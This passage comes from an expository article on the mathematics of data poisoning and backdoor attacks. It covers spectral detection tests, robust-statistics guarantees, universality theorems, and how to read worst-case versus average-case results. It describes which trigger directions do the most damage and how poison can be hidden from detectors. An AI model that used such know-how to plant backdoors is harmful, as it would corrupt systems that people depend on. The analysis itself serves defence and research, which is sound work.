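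Granziol and Flynn write that dataset custodians "now have a principled spectral test" and that regulators gain "a quantifiable criterion". In the same passage, they caution that they consider only poisoning by a signal common to all poisoned samples, and that their theory does not extend to deep networks. An auditor could treat a positive result as a reason to investigate, but a negative result would not show that the dataset is free of poisoning.

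### The same words with different meanings

| Word | Sense in average-case work | Sense in robust statistics | Mistaken inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | One fixed trigger added to a share of the samples | Any points at all, up to a share ε | A formula for the trigger covers every poison with the same ε |
| Outlier | An eigenvalue outside the bulk | A sample that doesn't come from the clean distribution | If no eigenvalue is an outlier, no sample is |
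| Robust | Resistant to the attacks tested | Within a stated error for every corruption | A defence that stops several attacks has a guarantee |

The flat cloud is a counterexample to the inference about outliers.

The words "robustness" and "adversarial" are both ambiguous. "Robustness" appears in the title of Granziol's paper, which tests a defence against particular triggers, and in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), which offers certificates against adversaries who can "arbitrarily and adaptively modify a bounded number" of training examples. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* introduces "a tractable adversarial data model" in which the adversary adds the same vector to every poisoned sample.

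### The worst attack within a family

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* also identifies "the most damaging trigger direction", which is the direction in which the data vary least. A classifier has little other signal in that direction to counteract the trigger. The proof covers squared loss and compares triggers of equal strength that are nearly perpendicular to the difference between the class means.

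The theorem shows that an attacker who must add one vector of fixed length does best to choose a low-variance direction. It does not show that protecting those directions stops the worst attack, because an attacker with more freedom could use ten triggers or alter each sample differently. The paper leaves non-uniform poisoning strategies to future work.

### A rate without its sample size

Robust estimators of a Gaussian mean reach an error of order ε√log(1/ε) only once the defender has about d/ε² samples. That is around 40 times as many as the running example contains, so the rate does not apply there.

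Tran and colleagues state their lemma for unlimited data and add that it is "quite simple to convert" to finite samples. The conversion is mathematically simple, but the resulting theorem requires far more samples than the running example contains.

### What universality allows

Universality is a better reason to apply Gaussian results more widely. A prediction is universal if it holds for many distributions, usually because only their means and covariances matter in the limit. If the BBP threshold also holds for non-Gaussian data, it may seem to hold whatever the attacker does.

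Geng, He and colleagues (2026), in *BBP Transition for Deformed Inhomogeneous Random Matrices*, prove a recent theorem of this kind. They study an N × N symmetric matrix

X = H + A,

where H is noise and A is a fixed matrix of low rank. The noise must meet these conditions:

- The entries on and above the diagonal are independent and have mean zero, though each may have its own distribution.
- The variances in every row are scaled to add up to 1 (apart from a small adjustment on the diagonal for real matrices).
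- Very large entries are rare enough. If all the variances are equal, it is sufficient that extreme values contribute negligibly to the average fourth power of the rescaled entries.

If the largest eigenvalue a of A is greater than 1, the top eigenvalue of X converges to a + 1/a. Otherwise it converges to 2, the edge of the bulk. Gaussian noise gives the same limits. When the variances differ, no entry may account for too large a share of the variance in its row. Geng and colleagues give examples showing that their bounds on this share can't be relaxed in general.

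The theorem concerns symmetric noise matrices, but a defender works with a sample covariance matrix. *Asymptotics of ultra-high-dimensional generalized spiked sample covariance matrix* (2026) lists related results for sample covariance matrices and for signal-plus-noise matrices, which is the form a poisoned dataset takes in the spiked model.

Such theorems are useful to a defender because they allow many more kinds of clean data, and real features are never exactly Gaussian. But A is fixed before the noise is drawn, and the noise entries are independent, so the theorems don't cover an attacker who coordinates the poisoned points or chooses them after seeing the sample.

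A theorem about independent entries doesn't cover the earlier attack, which hid a displacement by subtracting part of the poisoned samples' average noise. Every entry still looked almost perfectly Gaussian, but the subtraction made the samples depend on one another.

*Matrix Concentration Inequalities and Free Probability II. Two-sided Bounds and Applications* (Bandeira, Cipolloni and colleagues, 2024) allows strongly dependent noise, but anyone using its results must first specify the mean and covariance of the entries. They could then calculate the effect of a given attack with that mean and covariance, but this would not bound the effect of every attack. The equivalence between oblivious and adaptive adversaries does not provide that bound either, because it requires a guarantee that already holds against every oblivious attack.

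### Universality for trained models

*Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (Dandi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the backdoor problem. It studies linear predictors trained on independent samples from a fixed number of groups, where a sample's label may depend on its group, so one group could be the poisoned samples. The main assumption is that within each group, the projection of a sample onto any parameter vector the model may use is nearly Gaussian. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, the training error has the same limit as for a mixture of Gaussians whose groups have the same means and covariances.

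This theorem allows non-Gaussian poison, but the attacker must still choose the poison's distribution in advance and draw from it independently. The centre of each group must also stay within a fixed distance of the clean mean as the dimension d grows. The attack with 250 copies of (1, 1, …, 1) breaks this condition because that point is √d from the clean mean.

Dandi and colleagues match each group separately, which also matters. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) shows that replacing a whole mixture with one Gaussian can give the wrong error values if the groups have different covariances, or if the weights that determine the labels are even slightly correlated with the group centres. A backdoor attack ties a group of samples to a label, so a single Gaussian is a particularly doubtful substitute for backdoored data.

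Universality can also depend on the training method. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) simulates regression on features whose values cluster around two points. Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance gave the right prediction error for squared loss, but not for a mix of squared and absolute loss. Papers also use "universality" more loosely. The trigger paper reports "universality well beyond our convex theoretical setting" in its experiments on a neural network, meaning that the same patterns appeared there.

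### An impossibility result is not a forecast

The opposite error is to read a worst-case theorem as a claim about all poison. In the mean-testing problem of Canonne and colleagues, an attacker who controls 5% of the data can hide a shift of up to about 0.13 in the clean mean, however many samples the defender collects. The theorem shows only that some choice of poison hides such a shift, so the shift may still be detectable in practice. If an attacker instead inserts 250 copies of one extreme point, a filter can remove them all and leave clean data to test.

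Real attackers may also be unable to carry out the worst-case attack. The hidden-direction construction behind the statistical-query bound requires precise control over the distribution of the features. An attacker who adds a grey pixel to photographs controls the features only indirectly, through a network that the defender has not yet trained. The 2018 detector caught many crude attacks of this kind.

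An impossibility result limits what a defender can guarantee, but experiments are needed to measure how often real attacks succeed. Granziol's phrase "when backdoors are inherently invisible" is broader than the theorem behind it, which covers only one kind of trace.

### The case for average-case models

An average-case model can make predictions about a specified attack that a worst-case bound cannot. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* considers an attacker who can choose any trigger strength for the training data but has a fixed strength at test time, as with a sticker on a stop sign. The theory predicts that a stronger training trigger helps the attack only up to a point. Beyond that point, the poisoned samples are so easy to fit that the model needs only a small weight on the trigger.

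With squared loss, negligible regularisation and identity covariance, the weight given by the formula is largest at a trigger strength of about 1/√ε, or about 4.5 standard deviations for ε = 0.05. A worst-case bound over all triggers up to a given strength can't show such a peak, because allowing stronger triggers never lowers the maximum.

The experiments support the prediction. With 5% poison, attack success on two classes of CIFAR-10 first rose and then fell as trigger strength increased, both for logistic regression and for a residual network averaged over 25 runs. Accuracy on clean images also rose with trigger strength. In the theory, this rise comes from sampling noise, so it would not appear in an analysis that assumes far more samples than dimensions. Sampling noise made up about 20% of the variance of the linear classifier's output at d/n = 0.32.

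Exact formulas are also easier to check than bounds with unspecified constants, where a factor-of-two error would be hard to notice. With negligible regularisation, Granziol and Flynn's formula for the average output on a triggered input approaches 2 as the trigger gets stronger. It should approach 1, because the poisoned training labels are all 1, and repeating the calculation from their definitions gives half the printed value.

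Predictions can also fail. The linear theory ties the effect of poisoning to the fraction of the data that is poisoned, which doesn't match what Souly and colleagues found in language models.

Average-case models are most relevant when nobody has optimised the poison. For example, a faulty camera might put the same mark on every picture from one source, and those pictures might share a wrong label. These models can also apply to an attacker who can upload marked pictures but can't inspect the rest of the dataset or predict the features that training will produce.

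### How to read a guarantee

Five questions help to avoid these mistakes:

1. What is fixed before what? An attacker who moves after the clean samples are drawn can adapt to them.
2. Who chooses the poison, and from which options?
3. How does n compare with d and d/ε²? For estimating a mean, chance matters more than worst-case poison when n is well below d/ε².
4. Which quantity does the theorem bound or predict?
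5. Is the result about detection or harm?

The table applies them to Granziol and Flynn's theorem on regression and to the fast test of Canonne and colleagues.

| Question | Regression with a fixed trigger | Fast test of a Gaussian mean |
|---|---|---|
| What is fixed first? | The trigger and the poison fraction are fixed before the data are drawn. | The clean samples are drawn before the adversary acts. |
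| Who chooses the poison? | The attacker chooses one vector to add to every poisoned sample, whose label is then flipped. | The adversary replaces up to εn samples with any values. |
| How large is n? | It grows in proportion to d, and the formula is exact only in the limit. | With d = 10⁶, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it is about 10⁶, far below d/ε² = 10¹⁰. |
| Which quantity? | The theorem predicts the distribution of the model's output on a new input with the trigger. | The theorem bounds the chance of wrongly deciding whether the clean mean is zero or at least α long. |
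| Detection or harm? | It concerns harm, and doesn't help to find the poisoned samples. | It concerns detection of a shift in the clean mean, not detection of poison. |
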